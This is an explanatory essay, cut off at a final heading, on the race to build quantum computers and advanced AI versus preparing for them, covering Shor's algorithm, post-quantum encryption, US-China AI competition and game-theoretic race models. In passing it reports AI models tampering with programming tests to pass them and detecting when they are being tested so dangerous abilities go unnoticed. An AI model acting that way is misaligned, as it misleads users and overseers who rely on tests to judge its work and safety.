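# Racing to be first or preparing to be ready: quantum computers and advanced AI

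## What are the two races, and what does it mean to be ready?

On 22 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed two executive orders about quantum computers, machines that calculate with the quantum states of objects such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits. One, the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), starts a national effort to build a quantum computer large enough for scientific discovery. The other, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), gives federal agencies until 2030 and 2031 to replace the encryption on their most important systems, because a bigger quantum computer could break it. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said at the ceremony that "innovation and security have to be balanced" (Defense One, *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its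 use*, 2026).

Artificial intelligence involves the same mix of racing and preparing. Companies and governments compete to build the most capable systems, and some of them also test those systems for danger and argue about whether to slow down. Mathematicians have known since 1994 what a large quantum computer would do to encryption, but nobody has an equally exact account of the dangers of more capable AI.

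### What a quantum computer does differently

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses quantum bits, or qubits. A qubit can be in a superposition, a blend of 0 and 1 in which each value has a number called its amplitude. Two qubits have four amplitudes, one for each of the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11. Three qubits have eight, and each additional qubit doubles the count. But measuring the qubits yields only one string. The chance of getting a given string is the square of the size of its amplitude, and the measurement destroys the rest of the superposition.

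The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Shor, I'll do it* that a quantum computer can in some sense try all possible divisors of a number, but anyone who then looks at the result sees a random divisor, almost certainly a useless one. The popular account, in which the machine tries every answer at once and then picks the right one, is therefore wrong.

A quantum computer's advantage comes from interference. Amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative, so two routes to the same outcome can cancel. The mathematician Peter Shor gives a two-qubit example in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*. A certain operation produces a particular outcome half the time when applied to either of two states, but never when applied to the right blend of them. Designing a quantum algorithm means arranging for routes to wrong answers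 to cancel while routes to the right answer reinforce each other, and researchers know how to do that only for problems with a suitable structure.

That is why Aaronson (2008), in *The Limits of Quantum Computers*, expected enormous speedups on a few tasks and only modest gains on most others. A quantum computer would not make email or spreadsheets any faster. *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (Bennink, Blume-Kohout and colleagues, 2026), written by planners at the US Department of Energy's laboratories, similarly describes specialised machines that would work beside ordinary supercomputers, mostly on simulations of materials, molecules and subatomic particles.

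### Physical and logical qubits

A physical qubit is one hardware unit of quantum information, such as an ion, an atom or a superconducting circuit. It typically holds its state for only microseconds to seconds, depending on the hardware, according to Camps and colleagues (2025) in *Quantum Computing Technology Roadmaps and Capability Assessment for Scientific Computing*. Operations on it also go wrong, and estimates of what code-breaking would take commonly assume one error in a thousand operations. Bennink and colleagues note that a calculation of a billion operations needs an error rate of no more than about one in a billion, so physical qubits are far too error-prone to run it on their own.

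Engineers get around this by spreading one unit of information over many physical qubits, which together form a logical qubit. They repeatedly make measurements that reveal errors without revealing the stored information, and an ordinary computer works out the correction. This helps only if the physical qubits' error rate is below a threshold. Each enlargement of the group then cuts errors by a constant factor, whereas above the threshold it adds errors.

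In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, Google Quantum AI (2024) got below the error-correction threshold with a logical qubit made of 101 physical qubits, which lasted 2.4 times as long as the best of them. Each increase in the logical qubit's size roughly halved its error rate. The logical qubit only stored information, and it still failed about once in every 700 rounds of correction.

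When a company announces a number of qubits, it matters whether they are logical or physical. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key would take 1,399 logical qubits but 897,864 physical ones. That is about 640 physical qubits for each logical one, including those needed to carry out the harder operations and move information around.

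### Why Shor's algorithm threatens encryption

Two strangers need a shared secret key before they can exchange secret messages. Public-key encryption lets them agree on one over an open line, and it also lets anyone check a digital signature. In RSA, the best-known method, the owner of a key publishes a very large number made by multiplying two primes. Anyone can use that number to lock a message, but unlocking it requires knowing the primes. Multiplying the primes is quick, but an ordinary computer can't feasibly recover them from the product at the sizes in use. Żarski and colleagues estimate that the best attack with an ordinary computer on a 2,048-bit key would take about 2^112 operations, a number with 34 digits.

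Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other method in common use, relies on a different problem, the discrete logarithm. Roughly, an attacker sees the result of repeating a known operation many times and has to work out the number of repetitions.

In 1994 Shor, then at AT&T, found a way for a quantum computer to solve both kinds of problem quickly. For factoring, the number of quantum steps grows a little faster than the square of the number of digits, so doubling the length of the key makes the attack take a little more than four times as long. The method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern, which can be shown with a number as small as 15.

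1. Pick a number, say 2, and take its powers: 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on.
2. Divide each by 15 and keep the remainder. This gives 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, which repeats every four places, so the period is 4.
3. Halve the period and raise 2 to that power, which gives 4.
4. Take the numbers on either side of 4. They are 3 and 5, the prime factors of 15.

With larger numbers, the neighbours *b* − 1 and *b* + 1, where *b* is the result of step 3, are usually not the primes themselves, but each shares one prime with the target number, which Euclid's algorithm can find. This works because *b*² leaves remainder 1 when divided by the target number, so (*b* − 1)(*b* + 1) is a multiple of that number. When neither neighbour is a multiple on its own, each must be divisible by one of the two primes.

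Some starting numbers don't work, because the period is odd or because *b* + 1 is a multiple of the target. The physicist David Mermin (2007), in *What has quantum mechanics to do with factoring?*, puts the chance of a good pick at 50% or better, so the chance that twenty picks all fail is less than one in a million.

None of those four steps is inherently quantum, but step 2 is hard for large numbers. For a 400-digit number, the period may have hundreds of digits, and the sequence looks like random noise until it repeats. Shor's algorithm uses the quantum computer only for this step. The machine prepares a superposition of a huge range of powers, each paired with its remainder, and then applies the quantum Fourier transform. Contributions that fit the true period add up, and the rest cancel. In Shor's illustration, the period is 10 and the machine can return any value from 0 to 255. The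 measured value is very likely to be close to a multiple of 25.6, which is 256 divided by 10. Ordinary arithmetic then gives the period, sometimes after a few repeat runs.

Most encryption by volume does not have this weakness. Once two computers share a key, they usually scramble the message itself with a method such as AES, which has no such pattern to find. The best quantum attack considered against AES is a general search method called Grover's algorithm, which takes roughly the square root of the usual number of tries. For 128-bit AES, that still means about 2^64 steps in sequence, and dividing the work among many machines helps little. Żarski and colleagues note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still approves 128-bit AES.

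But the two sides often use public-key encryption to share the AES key. An eavesdropper who records the whole exchange today and breaks the public-key part years later gets the AES key as well. NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk* warns of this practice, called "harvest now, decrypt later", even though it describes present quantum computers as much too small and unstable to threaten cryptography.

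The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which uses public-key methods that run on ordinary computers and rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly with a quantum computer. Good Morning America reported that Trump called it "quantum cryptography" at the signing ceremony, but that term means using quantum physics itself to protect messages. NIST's *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?* explains the difference. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Nobody has proved that they will withstand every possible quantum attack, so confidence in them rests on years of experts trying to break them.

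### Frontier models, alignment and recursive self-improvement

The AI race concerns general-purpose systems, which can write, program, analyse images and do many other kinds of work. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so models lose the label as better ones appear. As of December 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the leading models that the public can use.

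Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. A very capable model can be poorly aligned. For instance, it might pass a programming test by tampering with the test when its user wanted working code. Quantum computers don't have this problem. A code-breaking quantum computer, one large and reliable enough to break commonly used public-key encryption, does harm only if its owner chooses to break someone's encryption. An AI system can do harm because of how someone uses it or because it does something nobody asked for.

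Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which are then used in the same way. Developers already have models write code for later models, but how much of the loop still depends on human researchers is an open question. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, considers it plausible that progress before 2030 could slow down, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. Dramatic acceleration would leave the least time to prepare, because researchers would have to assess each new model's capabilities as quickly as new models arrived.

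### Two uses of the same money, people and time

Racing means spending resources to reach a milestone before a rival does. Readiness planning is work done before a technology arrives so that its arrival causes little harm. In practice, it means listing the exposed systems, setting standards and deadlines, preparing and testing replacements, and putting a named person in charge. Both draw on the same budgets and often the same scarce specialists, and competition can bias the choice between racing and preparing. The term "race dynamics" refers to how competition to be first changes how much risk each competitor accepts.

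An organisation can race and plan at the same time. The White House issued both orders within a day. LaMontagne's *The Quantum Computing Race Is on, but Who's in the Lead?* lists IBM with Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the world's largest investors in quantum computing. IBM's chief executive attended the signing and praised both orders. In AI, Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their own increasingly capable models.

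Some work serves both purposes. The White House order on building quantum computers also requires a national centre to measure how well these machines perform, and yearly reports on what their growth means for national security, including the move to new encryption. Good measurements can help builders show progress and defenders judge how much time they have left to prepare.

How much racing and preparing compete for resources depends on the technology. A bank can replace its encryption to prepare for quantum computers without delaying the work of building them. But an AI company that tests a new model thoroughly before release may well launch it later than a rival that skips the tests.

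### Four questions to ask of each technology

Being ready starts with knowing in advance what the harm will be, so that people know what to protect. Policymakers dealing with AI face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for proof, they may leave society exposed. The problem is much smaller for encryption, because the vulnerable methods are already identified and anyone can look for them.

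A known harm still needs a defence that competitors will adopt, and they have much less reason to resist one that doesn't slow their own progress. Finally, somebody has to notice when the danger becomes real. The owner of a code-breaking quantum computer could keep it secret and read other people's messages. In AI, testing before release has become less reliable because models more often detect that they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

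| Question | Code-breaking quantum computer | More capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm specified in advance? | Yes: it breaks RSA and elliptic-curve encryption | Only in part |
| Does a defence exist? | Yes, except for data that someone has already copied | Incomplete ones |
| Can people install the defence without slowing the technology? | Yes | Often not |
| Will anyone know when the technology passes the danger point? | Perhaps only its owner | Perhaps not even its developer |

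## What would a company or a country gain by being first?

American officials who oppose slowing AI down mostly point to China. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. The next day President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but called losing the American edge a national security threat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had gone further on 8 September, saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI and implying that even the large US defence budget would not protect the country (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). *Iron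 Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI* (NDTV Profit) also quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, tries to explain how a lead in AI becomes power over other countries, which none of these remarks does. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and capable AI could replace many of them. A government could also put a better model to military use within weeks. Anthropic's example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026 and which could find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. If a Chinese laboratory had built it first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it.

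In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay behind his September appeal, Amodei (2026) argues that refusing to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. In a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*, Amodei adds that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, he writes, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

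Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what it would be leading in, by how much and for how long. One country may have the best model while another has more robots, factories and trained engineers, and drones need all of those. This is a good objection to "whoever wins AI wins", but it is weaker against the hacking example, because a model can break into computers without a factory. Anthropic has a commercial stake in its argument, since the tighter chip controls it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors.

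Money is one motive. In late September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In its draft prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to more than $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, partly because most give their best models away.

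It is less clear that these rewards go to whoever is first. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead to act on its mission, and its prospectus suggests it could afford to. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi reads Amodei as conceding that a company can set a good example from second place. He adds that Anthropic's push towards more powerful systems encourages others to race.

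### What a quantum lead would buy

A country with the first code-breaking quantum computer could gain the most by reading other people's secrets without their knowing. It could start with years of recorded messages. In *Before Q-Day*, Kop and Federici (2026) write that online banking, software updates, private business networks and much government and military traffic depend on the encryption that such a computer could break. They want the United States to deploy strategically significant quantum capabilities before China does, a goal that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, has set for 2030.

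The commercial claims are broader and less certain. IBM has committed more than $10 billion to its quantum plans, and the US Commerce Department has signed letters of intent worth about $2 billion with quantum firms. Kop and Federici name drug discovery, climate modelling and materials science as likely uses. But few problems suit a quantum computer, and a drug company can rent time on whichever machine is best. A builder that is a year ahead therefore gains a year of better sales, but a rival that arrives later can still compete for the same customers.

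Some observers think China will get there first. *Underestimating China*, an essay by the head of the consultancy Applied Quantum, makes the fullest case. It quotes John Martinis, who led Google's quantum team in 2019 and estimated then that China was about three years behind. In December 2025, he said that the United States might be "nanoseconds" ahead. The essay also argues that when Beijing names a technology in a five-year plan, it invests heavily and dominates the field within 10 to 20 years, as it did with electric cars, solar panels and high-speed rail. The plan adopted in March 2026 lists quantum technology first among its "future industries".

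A list of successes can't show how often the method fails. The essay says that Western export controls are speeding up Chinese supply chains for quantum parts, as they did for semiconductors. But Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei makes only 4% as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The essay acknowledges other weaknesses. Most of the world's specialists in quantum error correction, 1,800 to 2,200 people, work in the United States and Europe. Alibaba and Baidu closed their quantum laboratories, and outsiders can't verify many Chinese results.

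Google announced in December 2024 that it had got below the error-correction threshold, and a Chinese team did so about a year later with a processor called Zuchongzhi 3.2. That gap is a better guide than Martinis's "nanoseconds", which was a joke, but it reflects only published work. The US-China Commission assumes that China hides its most advanced capabilities, and Martinis expects both countries to keep more of their breakthroughs secret.

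### How long does a lead in AI last?

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in an essay of 30 November that the best US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. That is why he called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial".

Other estimates of China's lag are similar. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and writes about AI risk, puts it at six and a half months, based on when American models reached the scores that the best Chinese models get now. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, estimated it at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

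The gap in computing power is much wider. 80,000 Hours puts the US advantage over China at roughly sixteenfold. Anthropic cites a study projecting about an elevenfold advantage if the United States tightens controls on Chinese access to American chips.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in November 2025, estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years. If each further tenfold increase adds the same amount, a sixteenfold advantage should give a lead of about 14 to 29 months. The observed gap is less than half of that, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference in some other way.

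One explanation is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is far cheaper than discovering everything independently. On 8 September three US security agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies had done this across millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024. Bessent told a House committee that distillation was a "polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation as groundless the next day and credited the country's own technological strength, Soha's *Mỹ ‘sẽ không còn tương lai’ nếu thua Trung Quốc* reports.

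Anthropic describes distillation as one of two workarounds that keep Chinese developers close, along with getting restricted American chips through smuggling or foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the broader term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by riding behind another. Besides distillation, Chinese developers can copy efficiency methods that American ones have already proved, buy similar training data more cheaply and read researchers' blog posts. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind now, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States so closely. The second figure is close to the low end of what the computing gap alone would suggest.

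If that is right, Sacks's "every month counts" is misleading, because a follower who depends on the leader slows down when the leader does. The dependence also limits what the leader can gain, because each new American model helps Chinese developers build their next one unless the company that made it keeps it secret and gives up the sales.

Anthropic argues that leads will soon last longer, because more computing power allows more experiments, these produce better methods, and AI systems will increasingly run the experiments themselves. A lead of a few months could then grow to 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the US government blocks chip smuggling and distillation. The lead hasn't grown that much yet. Chinese models are still about six months behind, nearly two years after DeepSeek's January 2025 release led many people to say that China had caught up. The case for racing depends heavily on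 this forecast. Being first could matter for decades if AI-run research makes leads compound, but if rivals keep catching up within months, it would give a short advantage and some time to repair weaknesses before others can exploit them.

### A prize that shrinks when its targets prepare

A code-breaking quantum computer is valuable to a spy only while the spy's targets use encryption it can break. Suppose an intelligence service gets one at the start of 2035 and wants to read the messages of a foreign ministry whose secrets stay useful for ten years. If the ministry still relies on RSA, the service can read whatever it has recorded since 2025 and everything the ministry sends afterward. If the ministry switched to post-quantum methods at the end of 2030, the service gets only the recordings from 2025 to 2030, which lose value every year. If the ministry made the same switch but its secrets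 stay useful for only four years, the service gets nothing useful.

So a country can take away much of what a rival would gain from building a quantum computer first by changing its own encryption, even if it has no quantum programme. The same change works against every government or criminal group that might build the machine. Whoever builds one first also has a reason to keep it secret, because the news would push the remaining targets to switch.

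The protection is uneven, though. The US deadlines of 2030 and 2031 bind federal systems, but officials only urge banks, utilities and hospitals to move. Kop and Federici also point out that weapons, industrial controls and satellites, which are some of the targets an enemy would value most, are among the slowest to change.

Similarly, an AI model that finds security flaws is less useful to an attacker once defenders have fixed them. Anthropic reports that the developers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Each fix reduces what an equally capable Chinese model could exploit in Firefox some months later.

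But the defenders needed the advanced model to find the bugs, so their preparation depended on someone friendly having built it first. They also have to repeat this preparation with each generation of models, because new software brings new flaws and a stronger model may find ones that an earlier model missed.

A country can change its encryption to guard against a rival's quantum computer, but it has no equivalent defense against most of what a rival could gain from advanced AI, such as faster scientific research or higher productivity. Some safety work also makes winning more valuable, because a powerful system is worth more if it reliably does what its owner wants. Good alignment research could therefore make racing both less dangerous and more attractive.

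### Is racing itself the danger?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) argues that the United States may not yet be in an AI race and should avoid starting one. The race would be for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, and then for superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The paper warns that the United States could lose, that the race could cause a war, and that humanity could lose control of AI whoever won.

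The argument about losing is that at most one side can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the American one. The argument about war is that competition speeds up military AI, which leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis and may tempt them to automate nuclear launch decisions. Nobody can count AI capability as they count missiles, so both sides may think they would win a war. A government that saw its rival's AI improving very quickly might attack to avoid falling permanently behind. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims, is an obvious place for such a war to start.

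Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over software that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to stop a rival from gaining an advantage.

They consider loss of control the gravest danger. A race favours builders who ignore safety, because they can build a powerful system faster. It also leaves less time for alignment research and makes rivals less willing to share what they learn. When several groups can each go ahead alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

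Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who supports racing, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety when the dangerous period came. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first or refuse American terms, and that Washington would use the time for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about safety. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home.

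The three warnings depend on different facts. The possibility of losing is a reason not to race only if staying out keeps China out too. If China will race regardless, holding back would make the United States more likely to lose. The danger of losing control of an AI system doesn't depend on China in the same way, because a misaligned system would be just as harmful whichever country built it.

Much therefore depends on whether China is racing now. Rendall and colleagues say there is little public sign of it, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This fits Astral Codex Ten's account of Chinese strategy, in which China accepts being a year or two behind in models, spends a decade catching up in chips, and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons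 sooner. But Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, has said that China will never let any country achieve AI dominance. That is a vow to prevent an American victory, and it may be a response to American talk of winning.

Still, a country can follow closely without aiming for superintelligence. If Chinese developers remain about six months behind, they will reach dangerous capabilities soon after American ones do, whatever the Chinese government intends. The paper's argument is strongest against trying to win at any cost, and weaker as a reason to give up a lead. Rendall and colleagues don't propose that the United States stop. They want it to do more safety research, share the results even with rivals, and seek cooperation. They note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

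Anthropic and Rendall's group agree that a close race would weaken safety. Anthropic wants to prevent one by getting further ahead. Bauschard's objection applies to this plan, because China's government could see a lead that the US government considers a safety margin as a sign that its chance to act is running out.

### The bomb that Germany wasn't building

In 2024 the US-China Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The original Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission in Strasbourg found the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany wasn't close to having a bomb, as he recounts in *Alsos* (1947). Allied forces confirmed this in April 1945, when they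 captured German uranium and the country's last experimental reactor. Germany surrendered in May, but the project continued. The Americans tested their first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he explains why his colleagues stayed. Many wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers.

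This is an imperfect example of a race without a reason because there was still a war with Japan, although Japan was a target for the bomb rather than a serious competitor in building it. By then the project had its own workforce, momentum and new purposes. American AI companies would also have reasons to keep going if China dropped out, since they are only months apart and are competing for a market worth trillions of dollars.

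## Why does competition push developers to take more risk?

An AI company may take a risk it would prefer to avoid because it expects a rival to take it anyway. Researchers have studied this pressure mostly with mathematical models. The models leave out much of what real companies do, but they show clearly which assumption produces the danger and how changing that assumption affects the result.

### Winning by skipping precautions

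Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model uses these quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- *s* is a team's safety level, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
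- *e* is enmity, from 0 if the teams don't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by dropping precautions. Dropping all of them adds 1 to the team's score. This seldom changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it guarantees a win over fully careful rivals if capabilities range only from 0 to 0.1.

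A team may know its staff and budget without knowing how hard AI is to build, so it may not know its own capability. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all the teams are in the same position. The equilibrium is then the safety level that none of them would want to change if the others kept to it.

1. If every team chooses *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*.
2. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*μ*, however many rivals it has.
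3. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The team therefore gains *dse*/*μ*.
4. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail. This costs it *d*/*n*.
5. The gain and the cost are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*ne*). Safety can't exceed 1, so the teams choose whichever is smaller, 1 or *μ*/(*ne*).

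With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the chance rises to 80%. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster but still gives it the same advantage.

Enmity matters just as much. If it falls to one half, the teams in a two-team race choose complete safety, and the risk in a five-team race drops from 80% to 60%. Treasury Secretary Bessent expressed an enmity close to 1 when he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI.

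### Why more information can raise the risk

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that enmity is still 1. The most capable team leads the runner-up by 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing just under 0.4, and would prefer an almost 40% chance of success to letting the leader win. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 0.1, which makes a disaster 90% likely.

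A team with a bigger lead can be more cautious. When *μ* is 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five, so the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Without any information, the risk was lower, at 50% and 80%, because no team could tell that the race was close.

Armstrong and colleagues find that complete ignorance is always the safest of the cases they study. Teams that know only their own capability face the same 67% and 83% in this example, although the two kinds of knowledge have different effects at other values of *μ* and *e*. But each team in the model chooses its safety level once and can't respond if a rival breaks a promise, so information can't help the teams keep an agreement.

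### How much each company gains by hurrying

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantitatively models a race between three AI companies. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and decides how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers.

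Using a model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down therefore means companies know more about safety when they reach each stage, but it also exposes the world to each stage for longer. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only increase the risk.

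Suppose a company considers arriving a month later than planned. The delay would reduce its expected payoff by 0.25% because later profits are worth less than earlier ones. It would also make the company less likely to win a commercial prize that makes up half of what the industry stands to gain. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, and the lower chance of winning after losing a month would reduce the expected payoff by about another 2.5%. The total reduction would be about 2.75%.

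In return, the company gets a lower risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three companies' stakes. Gan measures this risk by adding up each month's hazard. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. But a company that slows down alone reduces only the third of the hazard that comes from its own models. It will accept the delay only if a month's delay by the whole industry would cut the total by at least three times 2.75%, or about 0.083. Its rivals would also benefit from its caution, but it has no reason to count their benefit. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

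If a common rule slowed all three companies together, none would lose ground and one would still win the prize, so they would lose only the 0.25% for waiting with each extra month. As a group, they would do best to keep slowing down until another month removed less than 0.0025 of hazard. A racing company stops slowing down at a threshold 33 times as high.

| Scenario in Gan's model | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
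|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

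The 69-month rule would nearly halt research. Capability still grows because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do, so it grows nearly 3,000-fold by the end. It is hard to see why companies would keep buying chips at that rate unless customer demand grew almost as fast. The 12-month limit is easier to imagine, but it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

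Most of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule comes from the contest for the prize, but the exact share depends on whether Gan first removes the contest or the hazard externality, the harm a company causes but ignores. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If Gan removes the externality first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The two make each other worse because a company that ignores two thirds of the harm it causes will take three times as much risk for any given gain, including a better chance of the prize.

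### Where the numbers come from

These figures are scenario assumptions and their consequences, not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to do so. The result therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for companies to race this hard, but it can't be evidence that real companies do.

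Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest's share of the gap, averaged over the two ways of counting, also falls from 65% to 44%.

In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 5% to 10%, although these aren't for a takeoff at full speed. In Gan's model, if the risk is below about 12%, companies would put more than half their computing power into research even without competition, because a catastrophe would be too unlikely to outweigh what they would lose by waiting.

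The overall pattern holds up better than any single figure. Racing is still more dangerous than a common rule when Gan makes the takeoff longer or shorter, and competition is still a large part of the reason in most of the variations.

### One cautious company, open research and the White House accord

In Gan's model of three competing companies, if one company alone cuts its research to the limit a common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the improvement the limit would bring if it bound all three. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

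Open-source research does much better in its ideal form, in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each company's research would also move all three forward together, so each would bear the full danger of its own contribution. The companies would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without being forced to.

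Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and either would bring back part of the race. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings. The model includes only the danger from misaligned AI, not the danger from people who would use open research to cause harm. The open-source result is therefore better read as an explanation of why secrecy encourages racing than as a reason to publish everything.

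Gan then applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. The accord leaves each company's reward for hurrying unchanged, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. It could still reduce risk by increasing safety work. If every company gave 25% of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety effort would lower it to 4.1%.

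Part of the difference arises because racing companies respond to the extra safety by speeding up. They raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which leaves none for serving customers. A real company could not do this for long, but Gan's companies can because the model ignores what customers pay during the race.

### When rivals can watch and respond

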